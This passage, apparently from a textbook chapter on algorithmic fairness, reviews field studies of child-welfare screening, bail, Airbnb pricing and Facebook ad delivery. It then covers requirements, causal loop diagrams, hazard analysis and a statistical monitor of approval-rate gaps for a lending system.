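The rate of lenient bail also differs from the release rate, because some defendants given stricter terms can pay for their release. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the law's effect had disappeared by 2016. A simulation that assumed judges always followed the recommendations would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit, even if the risk scores were perfectly accurate.

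### Child protection in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that draws on county records such as earlier reports, court cases and jail stays. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether a court would place the child in foster care. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20 for the family, based on the child with the highest score. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it.

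An investigation can bring help, but it can also be intrusive and frightening, so it isn't obvious whether a needless investigation or a missed one is worse. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated with the shares the tool alone would have selected, assuming a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The first analysis found a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for the workers using it.

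The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

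A demographic parity test of the tool would have found a gap of almost 18 points, while the system that used it had a gap of 7. This is the clearest case here of a system that was fairer than its model, at least by that measure. The workers prevented most of the disparity that full automation would have caused. But the first two rows are nearly the same, so these figures do not show that adding the tool changed much.

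The correction also weakened the comparison with the tool, because the cutoff of 15 no longer matched the workers' volume of investigations. Cheng and colleagues had chosen that cutoff partly because the two were similar. In the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 59 percent of the Black and white children, while the workers ordered investigations of 47 percent. The difference in volume probably doesn't explain the result, because the tool's gap is still 11.7 points under a stricter cutoff that selects only the children marked for mandatory investigation, about 27 percent of the total.

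The finding on accuracy did reverse. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were more accurate than the workers', by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the second, the workers' decisions were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. Their measure also has a more basic problem, because the decision affects the outcome. A child whose family the county doesn't investigate is presumably less likely to enter foster care and more likely to be the subject of another report.

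### Why the workers disagreed with the score

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021. The workers considered the specific allegation and tried to allow for the tool's limitations. In a case described by the research group GroupLens (2022), a worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have such records, ignoring old ones would narrow the racial gap even if no worker considered race.

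The pattern of disagreement fits this account better than a deliberate attempt to balance the numbers. In the first analysis, workers investigated about 13 percent of all Black children even though the tool alone would have screened them out. Workers trying only to reduce the gap would have had no reason to investigate those children.

Some of the apparent disagreement may not have been real. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score for most of the period studied, until December 2017. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, so they could count a worker as rejecting a score that the worker never saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the effects of the same fault and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This is better evidence of useful human judgment than Green and Chen found among their online participants, who were poor at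 recognizing wrong scores.

### Did the tool narrow the gap?

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with full automation purely theoretical, because the county never intended to let the tool decide alone. They instead measured how the racial gap in investigations changed when the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool, which reduced it by 3.1 points.

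The default for high scores may explain how a tool with a wider gap than the workers could make their decisions more equal. Suppose that, without the tool, workers investigate 80 percent of high-scoring reports about Black children and 70 percent of those about white children. If the default leads them to investigate four fifths of the reports they would otherwise have left uninvestigated, the figures rise to 96 and 94 percent. The gap among these reports shrinks from 10 points to 2, even if the tool gives high scores to Black families more often. In the real data, the gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, by 6.0 points, or 65 percent.

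The tool thus made workers treat similar cases more consistently, and workers rejected many of its recommendations. Both effects helped, but a fairness test of the tool would reveal neither. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found less variation among 29 screeners after the tool was introduced, which supports the claim that it made workers more consistent.

Their estimate is larger than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 points in the corrected data. They counted reports instead of children, and their data began five years earlier. In their yearly estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. The choice of years therefore affects how beneficial the tool appears.

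The county can also remove a child from home after an investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about half of the earlier gap. Investigators do not see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they investigated. As a comparison group, the researchers used abuse allegations that state law requires the county to investigate. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, so the evidence is weaker than for the effect on investigations.

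A smaller gap would not be an improvement if the county were missing more children in danger. The share of reports that screeners rejected but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black children. This is reassuring, but it only compares two periods, and the mandatory cases can't serve as a comparison group because screeners never reject them. The share also fell more for white children, both in percentage points and in proportion.

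Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation is desirable. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that the tool had reduced disparities in investigation rates, but that it might have worsened disparities in accuracy.

### A randomized test, and a changing workforce

The best confirmation comes from a field experiment at another child protection agency, reported in *Better Together?* (2025). Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether workers could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced excess investigations of Black children with low scores. They suggest that the score may have corrected a stereotype by prompting workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children.

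Random assignment rules out most of the other explanations that remain possible in the Allegheny studies. But Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4 percent of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the racial result rests on relatively few cases. The benefit also appeared at low scores in the agency where workers received only information, but mainly at high scores in the agency where the tool came with a default. An agency could get different results from the same model depending on whether it gives workers only information or adds a default.

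The effect can also change as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. If the senior workers in a place like Allegheny County retired, screening decisions could move closer to those the tool would make alone, even if the software stayed the same. The study found no racial difference in how experience affected decisions, so it isn't clear that the racial gap would widen. A county would still have reason to repeat its fairness measurements after high staff turnover.

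### Who adopts the tool

Airbnb hosts can choose whether to let the company's software set their nightly prices, whereas bail judges and call screeners receive a score whether they want one or not. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied what happened to hosts' incomes after Airbnb introduced this tool in 2015 (*Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, 2021). Before then, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places.

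Hosts who adopted the tool lowered their prices by 5.7 percent on average, but their daily revenue rose by 8.6 percent because they attracted more bookings. Black hosts gained more than white hosts, and among adopters the racial gap in revenue shrank by 71.3 percent. But Black hosts were much less likely to adopt the tool, and the gap across all hosts widened.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the tool adds $10 a day for a Black host and $5 for a white host. If 10 percent of Black hosts and 30 percent of white hosts use it, the average daily gain is $1.00 across all Black hosts and $1.50 across all white hosts, so the overall gap grows by 50 cents. The gap would shrink only if white hosts were less than twice as likely as Black hosts to use the tool.

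Zhang and colleagues found that a host's race did not affect the recommended price, so the tool would pass an attribute-flip test. A study of only the tool's users would be even more favorable, because it would show the gap narrowing. The whole system was less fair than either result suggests. They also argue that ignoring race may produce worse prices for Black hosts, because guests' demand for their properties responds differently to price. Using race to set prices would raise legal and ethical problems, but encouraging more Black hosts to try the existing tool would require no change to the model.

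The main uncertainty is that hosts chose whether to adopt the tool. Those who adopted it may have been paying more attention to their listings, which could explain some of their extra revenue. Comparing each host's revenue before and after adoption removes the effect of fixed differences between hosts, but not the effect of a sudden increase in effort.

Police officers similarly choose whether to act on each predicted hot spot. If they act mainly on predictions that match their own biases, as in Nick Lally's research described by Carnegie Mellon University, patrols can be uneven even when a test finds that the software selects neighborhoods evenly. Lally's observation doesn't measure this effect. To measure it, a department would need to record every prediction, whether officers acted on it, and what they did there.

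### Who sees an advertisement

An advertiser selects an eligible audience, and the advertising platform decides which of its members see the advertisement. Neither the advertiser nor the viewer can observe this decision directly. The platform normally makes it through an auction based on the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how each person will respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave them identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black. A check of the targeting settings would not have revealed these differences.

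In another experiment, the researchers made the pictures in the advertisements almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed in the way the hidden picture would suggest. Viewers could not have been reacting to a picture they couldn't see, so the platform's automatic analysis of the image must have influenced who received the advertisement.

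Advertising prices can also skew who sees an advertisement. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed equally at men and women. Over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so the platform was not simply responding to a lack of interest among women. The better explanation is that other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so the careers advertisement lost the auctions to be shown to them.

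This is a real example of the problem in Dwork and Ilvento's theorem, in which fair advertisers compete for one slot and produce an unfair result. Testing the platform's click predictions would not have revealed it, and might even have suggested that women would see the ad more often. Retraining the prediction model would not help. The advertiser could buy separate campaigns for men and women, but US anti-discrimination law restricts targeting job ads by sex, even when the aim is to reach both equally.

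These experiments measure who received an advertisement, not who got a job. Outside researchers also can't see the auctions, so they must infer the mechanism from the results of campaigns they pay for. But they can run several advertisements at the same time with the same audience and budget, which gives them a better comparison than most studies of courts or agencies have.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

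In June 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US Justice Department lawsuit accusing it of discrimination in housing ads. The settlement required Meta to change how it delivers those ads. In response, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023 and later extended it to ads for jobs and credit.

The system corrects delivery while a campaign is running:

1. The platform shows the advertisement to an initial group of people.
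2. The system measures the age, sex and estimated race of the audience so far, using totals instead of individual records. It estimates race from information such as surnames and postal codes.
3. It compares these totals with the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and could have seen the advertisement.
4. If the two differ, a controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the advertisement's bids to bring them closer, and the system measures again.

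If women are half of the eligible audience but have received only 35 percent of the views so far, the variance, as defined in the settlement, is 15 points. The settlement's targets for the end of 2023 applied to housing advertisements with more than 300 views. The variance had to be at most 10 points for sex in 91.7 percent of these advertisements, and at most 10 points for estimated race in 81.0 percent.

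This remedy acts on the measured audience that the whole process produces, so it can address a skew whether it comes from the response predictions, the prices or another advertiser's budget. That makes it an unusually direct answer to the weakness of testing models separately. However, it takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so it can't correct a skew in the eligible audience.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with real advertisements, using only the information available to any ordinary advertiser. The system reduced variance, but it also raised the price advertisers paid to reach each person. Fewer people therefore saw an advertisement for the same money, and some users missed opportunities they would otherwise have seen.

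The researchers also criticized the settlement for counting views instead of the people reached. Suppose an apartment advertisement reaches 100 men once each and 50 women twice each. The views are balanced, but twice as many men as women have seen the advertisement. Meta could also meet the settlement's terms by reducing views for the better-served group instead of increasing them for the other, and the settlement allowed Meta to apply the system only to smaller advertisers. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so balanced delivery does not require the higher cost.

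By the settlement's measure, ads were therefore delivered more fairly with the system than without it, but the people it was meant to help benefited less than one would expect from that measure. The settlement scheduled court oversight to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties agreed to extend it, Meta's use of the system has since depended on its own policy and other laws, and outside tests like these are the main way to find out whether delivery has changed.

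### Why field studies rarely isolate a feedback loop

None of these studies measures how a system's decisions return to it as data and alter its later decisions, partly because the designs that make the studies convincing exclude such feedback. Albright chose a period in which Kentucky's score stayed the same, so that any change in bail had to come from something else. Retraining the score midway would have confused the results, but retraining is one of the main ways a feedback loop works. Similarly, Facebook's reaction to a hidden picture could not depend on viewers' responses to it. The experiment identified the cause of the skew by excluding feedback within the campaign, but it does not show whether clicks on earlier campaigns had trained the software to react that way.

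There is probably a feedback loop in Allegheny County. The tool uses a family's earlier contact with the child protection system, and an investigation adds to that record, which could raise the family's score the next time someone reports it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what score the same family would have received without the investigation. They can't learn this by comparing investigated families with the others, because workers chose to investigate the families that worried them more.

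Comparing early years with later ones doesn't solve the problem either. The county replaced its model in November 2018 and updated it again in January 2019. The opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities, changed the reports coming in, and the pandemic later disrupted the whole system, so Rittenhouse and colleagues ended their data before it. If the racial gap in scores had grown over this period, any of these changes or the loop could have caused it. They could also explain why the gap in investigations partly returned after the tool's first year.

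Randomizing individual cases, as Grimon and Mills did, gives a reliable estimate of a score's immediate effect. Like the Los Angeles patrol trial, though, it cannot measure feedback, because all the cases enter the same records and a model retrained on them will affect both groups. To measure feedback, one set of offices would have to use a model retrained several times on only their own cases, while another set worked without a model. An agency that cannot arrange this could still investigate a small random sample of borderline cases regardless of their scores, which would provide some records that the model had not influenced.

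## What teams do, and how requirements and design can widen the analysis

A random sample of borderline cases is easier to plan before a system goes into use than to add once an agency or bank has settled its routines. The little evidence on how often development teams think that far ahead suggests that most concentrate on the data and the model.

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one South American software company in June and July 2024. The interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes and covered four projects, which involved sign language translation, predictive models for the energy industry, language models in education, and face recognition. Participants said they checked whether their data included different skin tones, ethnicities and genders, and whether the model gave stable results on new inputs. They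 had no standard procedure, and data scientists and programmers did most of this work. Some cited accuracy, precision and recall as measures of bias, but these can hide poor results for a small group unless someone calculates them separately for each group.

Several interviewees had not thoroughly tested how their model would respond to large changes in its data. One said that pressure for quick results had "impaired the critical analysis of the bias". Nobody seems to have mentioned feedback loops, but this is weak evidence that the teams ignored them. The published interview questions cover finding, managing and testing bias, but not what happens to people after a decision, and feedback is less obvious in a sign-language translator than in a lending model.

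Better tools might help, but many that researchers publish are hard to use. Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried 41 fairness testing tools and could install and use only five within two hours. The others, including Themis, mostly had installation problems or poor instructions. Only one of the five received regular updates. The test may have been too strict, since one of the five requires users to install IBM's AI Fairness 360, which was not among the five. The researchers also judged the tools themselves instead of watching professional testers use them. By their classification, 30 of the 41 tools examine only the model, the rest examine the data or the training program, sometimes along with the model, and none examines the environment.

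Documents written for practitioners cover a wider range. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, collected 686 passages from 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles. The most common topics on managing fairness were:

| Topic | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and bias mitigation | 55 | 23 |
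| Monitoring and evaluation in use | 31 | 22 |
| Data collection and preparation | 30 | 19 |
| Requirements and policy | 14 | 10 |
| Testing and evaluation | 9 | 7 |

Training receives the most attention, but almost as many documents discuss monitoring. Far fewer discuss requirements. These counts only show what people write about, and a company may recommend monitoring in a blog post without doing it.

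The gap between research and practice goes back to at least 2019. That year, Holstein and colleagues drew on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, and found that academic work focused mainly on removing bias from algorithms. Many practitioners could also influence what data was collected. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Building Fair Products* (2024) report that 65 percent have some control over data collection and that 73 percent deal with fairness problems by collecting more data, though the slides give no source for either figure.

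None of these studies measured whether a team's methods made its product fairer. Interviews at one company also can't show how common a practice is elsewhere, and people may describe their work as more careful than it was.

### Who is affected, and what should happen to them

Carnegie Mellon University's textbook chapter recommends starting with the purpose of the system, the people it affects and the ways it could harm them. For the bank, the list of affected people should include applicants, but also people who expect a refusal and never apply, families who depend on a borrower's home, and loan officers who have to explain the decisions. The harm may be a refused loan or worse service. Autistic customers, for example, might struggle with figurative language on the application form.

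A team can find such problems by showing early designs to the people concerned. If it can't reach them, it can invent representative users and consider what each would do. Microsoft Research has made a card game in which players write product reviews from different people's perspectives. These methods are cheap, but with invented users the team can find only the problems it thinks of.

The team then has to choose a fairness goal. The Carnegie Mellon University slides offer a rule of thumb: compare wrongful penalties across groups if the decision is punitive, and wrongful refusals if it is meant to help. By this rule, equal opportunity suits lending. But a loan may not help a borrower who defaults, so a bank that counts only wrongful refusals would miss the harm from lending too much. It could instead write two requirements about what happens to people:

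- Among residents who could repay a loan, the share who get one each year differs by at most 5 percentage points between groups.
- Over three years, the bank's loans do not lower either group's average credit score.

Because of selective labels, the bank would have to estimate the first from surveys and a few experimental loans. A measure that is easier to calculate may be a reasonable substitute, but the team should record what it replaces.

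People may also disagree about the goal. Holstein and colleagues found that some users of an image search engine objected when its developers tried to show more varied results for searches such as "CEO". The users saw this as manipulation, while the developers wanted to offer something for everyone. No test can settle such a dispute, so the team needs to explain its choice and decide who has the authority to make it.

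### Assumptions that connect the world to the data

A requirement about borrowers is not yet an instruction for a program, because the program sees only records. Software engineers often use a distinction from Michael Jackson's 1995 paper "The World and the Machine", which is the required reading for Carnegie Mellon University's *Gathering Requirements*. The requirement describes the world, while the specification describes what the software must do with its inputs and outputs. Assumptions about the environment connect the two:

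specification + assumptions → requirement

Suppose the specification is that the software approves the same share of good applicants in each group. This achieves the first requirement only if people who could repay are equally likely to apply in both groups. Say the software approves 75 percent of good applicants in each group, but 80 percent of the people who could repay apply in group a and only 60 percent in group b. Then 60 percent of the people who could repay get a loan in group a and 45 percent in group b, so the bank misses its requirement by 10 points even though the software meets its specification exactly.

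Other assumptions might be that credit scores reflect the ability to repay equally well in both groups, that loan officers follow the threshold, and that a refusal does not weaken anyone's next application. Writing these assumptions down lets the team check them. For instance, it can compare loan officers' decisions with the model's recommendations without changing the model.

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses software used in US health care to select patients with complex needs for extra care. Its designers wrongly assumed that the cost of a patient's past care reflected the patient's needs, which caused serious problems. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so the software tended to rate them as lower risk than they were. More accurate cost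 predictions would not have solved the problem, because the error was in treating cost as a measure of need.

Martin and colleagues think the designers would probably have avoided this mistake if Black community members had helped define the problem. This is plausible because people who have trouble getting care know that low spending does not mean good health. But nobody tested the idea, and participants would still have needed the power to change the design.

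### Drawing a causal loop diagram

Some assumptions are about how the system's own decisions change the world. A causal loop diagram shows these effects as arrows. A plus sign means that the two quantities move in the same direction if everything else stays the same, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, draw a simple diagram of lending with these arrows:

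| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | Loans received | + |
| Loans received | Borrowers | + |
| Borrowers | Payments made | + |
| Payments made | Average credit score | + (after a delay) |
| Borrowers | Loan defaults | + |
| Loan defaults | Average credit score | − |

A loop is reinforcing if its arrows have an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if the number is odd. The loop through payments has none, so it is reinforcing. Higher scores lead to more loans, more payments and still higher scores, while lower scores lead to fewer loans and fewer chances to rebuild a score. The loop through defaults has one minus sign, so it is balancing, but it still does harm because it reduces future defaults by shutting people out of credit.

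The team can then add missing factors and links. For example, if people apply less often when the bank refuses more of their group, the team can draw an arrow from approvals to applications. This creates another reinforcing loop, like the one in Palit and colleagues' simulation. Martin and colleagues advise including a factor even without data on it, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

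Signs alone can't show which loop is stronger, so Martin and colleagues also turned the diagram into equations. In their simulation, 80 percent of borrowers in one group and 60 percent in the other eventually repaid. After ten years, the bank either halved the credit score it required or gave people with lower scores more time to repay. Both changes raised its profit by almost the same amount. The lower threshold widened the gap between the groups' scores over the next ten years, while longer loans raised both groups' scores, especially those of the group less likely to repay.

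Martin and colleagues present this as a case where two equally profitable policies affect fairness differently. But they also say that scores followed almost the same path with the lower threshold as with no change, so the threshold can't have caused much of the widening.

The benefit of longer loans may also be partly a matter of timing. In their equations,

loans repaid per year = borrowers × chance of repaying / average loan term

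With 1,000 borrowers, a 60 percent chance of repaying and a five-year term, 120 people finish repaying each year. A ten-year term halves this to 60. If defaults follow the same formula, they fall from 80 a year to 40, but 40 percent of borrowers still default in the end. Longer loans give people more time to build up their scores before a default, but would usually also mean paying more interest. The numbers are invented, and the example mainly shows that a bank can consider changing the loan as well as the model.

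A diagram also reflects the views of whoever draws it. Jay Forrester, who developed this kind of modeling in the 1950s, later applied it to cities. Critics objected that the model contained his group's assumptions and neglected the experience of city residents. Later practitioners involved people with such experience in building the models, and Martin and colleagues recommend doing the same for machine learning. Participants first draw the trend they want and the trend they fear, which makes them decide whether they care most about credit scores, access to loans or financial well-being. Researchers have used this approach in public health and other fields, but Martin and colleagues report no case where it made a machine-learning product fairer.

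### Following each decision back to the data

The diagram may still leave out how changes in the world reach the software. The Carnegie Mellon University slides recommend asking how each output changes the world, and how that change affects later inputs. For the bank, the answers match four of the loops that Pagan and colleagues classified, and each suggests a possible response:

| Decision | Change in the world | What the software later receives | Possible response |
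|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan | Nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid | Training data without that outcome | Lend to a small random sample below the threshold |
| Approve a loan | The borrower repays or defaults | A changed credit score | Give more weight to income and savings |
| Refuse many people in a group | Others stop applying | Fewer applications from the group | Survey people who have not applied |
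| Charge a high interest rate | Payments become harder to afford | More defaults among people charged that rate | Record the rate and account for it in training |

The slides give three general responses: collect data that the system influences less, correct for the influence, or don't build the system. The textbook chapter suggests that a mortgage lender could leave automatic refusals out of its training data, using only applications that a person also reviewed. This stops the model from learning directly from its own refusals. But the model will learn any bias the reviewers have, and the problem of selective labels remains.

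Once a team has listed the paths, it can simulate the uncertain ones with FairSense. The list also shows what the simulation needs to include.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long looked for dangerous conditions in a design before anyone gets hurt. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers applying two of their methods to the social risks of machine learning. Failure mode and effects analysis looks for ways parts of a system or process could fail, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe states of the whole system. STPA seems better suited to feedback loops, because a lending system can do harm even when every part works as designed. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) similarly argues for analyzing the model, its developers and its users together, and provides a guideline for applying STPA to AI.

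Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, use STPA for ordinary software and count discriminatory service among the possible losses. The method has four steps:

1. List the people affected, the losses they could suffer, and the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses. Turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
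2. Map the controls that enforce the constraints. A control can be a software safeguard, a trained employee or a regulation.
3. Ask how each control could itself lead to a hazard.
4. Ask why that might happen, then change the design and repeat the analysis.

In the lending case, one loss is that reliable borrowers in group b can't get credit for years. A hazard that could lead to it is a bank retraining its model without knowing how refused applicants would have done. One control is the random sample of loans below the threshold. The third step uses a checklist of six ways a control can go wrong:

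| Problem | What could happen to the sample |
|---|---|
| Absent | The bank cancels it to save money |
| Incorrect | Loan officers choose the borrowers themselves |
| Mistimed | It starts only after many people have stopped applying |
| Wrong sequence | The bank retrains its model before the loans come due |
| Prolonged | The bank keeps making risky loans after it has enough data |
| Stopped early | It ends before most of the defaults occur |

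A team that had simply written "collect data on refused applicants" in its plan could easily miss several of these.

Hong and colleagues tried the method on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they listed 20 types of people or organizations, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They then designed controls for three hazards: poor personalization, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. The third step showed that their first monitoring plan did not ensure that anyone would regularly look at the dashboard or keep responding after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly check on the person responsible.

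That is a practical improvement, but the example gives little evidence about fairness, because none of the three hazards they pursued concerned discrimination. The large number of hazards is not strong evidence either, since many may be unlikely or trivial, and some only restate a loss, such as "lack of personalization", as a missing feature. Hong and colleagues did not compare their list with one from an ordinary planning meeting, or test whether the new controls reduced harm. For now, the main argument for hazard analysis in this field is its record in areas such as aviation, where accidents are usually easier to recognize than unfair lending.

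### Changing the system around the model

After finding a risk, a team can often change something other than the model. The Carnegie Mellon University chapter gives several examples, and each kind of change has its own drawbacks.

The simplest approach is to remove a distinction that the product doesn't need. A photo-captioning system that tended to call men doctors and women nurses could avoid the problem by calling both "healthcare workers". The captions would be less informative, which matters if a user needs to know who the doctor is. A bank could charge all approved borrowers the same interest rate, so that a biased risk estimate would no longer make some loans harder to repay. Its safest customers would then pay more and might go to another lender, and the bank would still have to decide whom to approve.

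A team can also suppress an output. After a photo service labeled people as apes, its developers blocked every result related to apes. This prevented the insult but made the service worse for photographs of animals and did not fix the model's poor recognition of some people. Similarly, the bank could hide repayment estimates for applicants unlike those in its training data. It would still have to decide on their applications, and if it refused them all, hiding the estimates would do more harm than showing them.

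Teams can also make errors less harmful. One tutoring program offers students extra exercises when it suspects cheating, instead of accusing them. A wrongly suspected student loses some time but is not punished. But if the detector is biased, one group still gets more extra work, and the milder consequence may make the bias harder to notice. The chapter suggests that a bank could report refusals only after a manual review. This might protect applicants from some of the later effects of a wrong refusal, but other lenders would have less information.

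Human review can catch errors that a fixed rule would miss. The chapter suggests that if a model is less accurate for first-time buyers or people with unusual jobs, the bank could review all of their applications by hand. But if 300 of 1,000 weekly applications need a 20-minute review, that takes 100 hours of staff time a week, and the people the review is meant to protect will probably wait longer. Reviewers can also copy a biased recommendation or add their own bias, as the hiring and bail studies showed. They need enough time and information to reach a different conclusion, and permission to act on it.

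Changing data collection can address the cause more directly, and the chapter describes it as one of the most effective ways to improve fairness. A bank could accept evidence of income from irregular work, or collect more records from a group for which its model is inaccurate. This takes time and requires applicants to share more personal information. More records of the same kind won't help if they measure the wrong thing, as in the health-care example.

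Experimental loans can also hurt borrowers, because those who default end up with lower scores. The bank should take this harm into account when it collects data this way, and could reduce it by keeping the loans small or limiting the effect of a default.

### Time, data and authority

Developers could reasonably object that they can't do all this. The teams that de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed already lacked time for ordinary bias tests. Hong and colleagues found their own analysis overwhelming without technical help, even for a simple chatbot.

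Language models reduce part of the work. In the trail example, listing hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. But people still have to judge the results. Hong and colleagues got 10 to 15 suggested controls for each hazard, so a team would have to read 500 to 750 suggestions to cover all 50 hazards. They also warn that developers may rely too much on the model's list or analyze the system less thoroughly. A team with little time would probably do better to trace the few ways its decisions affect its later data than to generate a complete list.

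Missing data are less of an obstacle at this stage than in testing. A bank needs repayment records to calculate equal opportunity, but it can recognize without them that it will never have records for the applicants it refuses. Developers can still draw a diagram when privacy rules keep them from seeing race or sex. Those rules do make the diagram harder to check later, and a team can't confirm that it has met a requirement about groups if it can't estimate who belongs to them.

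Authority is the hardest part of the objection to answer. A developer can point out that refusals will distort the next model, but usually can't decide to make experimental loans, change interest rates or hire reviewers. Developers at a company that writes software for clients, like the one in the interviews, probably have even less say in these decisions. The Carnegie Mellon University chapter describes fairness work as often voluntary, done outside employees' official jobs and with little effect on their chances of promotion. Its benefits are also hard to show, because success may mean that a problem never happens.

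The chapter therefore recommends making the work part of the normal process. Requirements documents would have a mandatory section on discrimination risks, named people would be responsible for each task, and managers would have to be willing to cancel a project. This could give developers the time and permission they lack, but it could also produce forms that nobody uses. As a safeguard, the bank could be required to include in its analysis, for each important assumption, the name of someone who can change the lending policy and the evidence that would lead them to change it.

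## Monitoring a deployed system, and what the law asks for

The evidence that would lead a bank to change its lending policy has to come from the system in use. A bank already keeps many useful records, but all of them can mislead:

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by group | A growing gap in approval rates | The mix of applicants may have changed |
| Repayments and defaults | Loans that harm one group more than another | Results come late, and only for approved loans |
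| Complaints and appeals | Mistaken refusals | Some people rarely complain |
| Applications by group | People giving up on the bank | A rival's better offer looks the same |
| Loan officers' overrides | Uneven use of the model | Some overrides have good reasons |

Appeals are especially easy to misread because groups may appeal at different rates. Suppose 10 of every 100 refused applicants in group a appeal, but only 2 of every 100 in group b, and half of the appeals in each group succeed. The bank then reverses 5 of every 100 refusals in group a and 1 of every 100 in group b, even if it made mistakes equally often in both.

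### A monitor for approval rates

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a program that estimates a fairness measure from a stream of decisions, without access to the model. For demographic parity, it needs only each applicant's group and the bank's decision:

1. It counts the applicants and the approvals in each group.
2. Whenever it has an unused decision from each group, it pairs them and calculates w, which is 1 if the bank approved only the applicant from group a, −1 if it approved only the one from group b, and 0 otherwise.
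3. It updates the estimated gap, which is the average of w over all n pairs: new estimate = (old estimate × (n − 1) + w)/n.
4. It calculates a margin of error ε and reports the estimate plus or minus ε.

The margin is

ε = √((u − l)² ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here u and l are the highest and lowest possible values of w, 1 and −1, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.72/√n. If the bank keeps approving applicants at the rates in the first lending table, the monitor reports:

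| Pairs | Approved, group a | Approved, group b | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 15 points | −12 to 42 |
| 400 | 200 | 140 | 15 points | 1 to 29 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 15 points | 6 to 24 |

If pair 101 consists of an approval in group a and a refusal in group b, the estimate rises to 16/101, or 15.8 points.

The bank has to decide which interval should trigger a warning. If it sets the warning to trigger when the whole interval is above 5 points, a steady gap of 15 points triggers it after 738 pairs. That takes about 7,400 applications if group b makes up a tenth of applicants.

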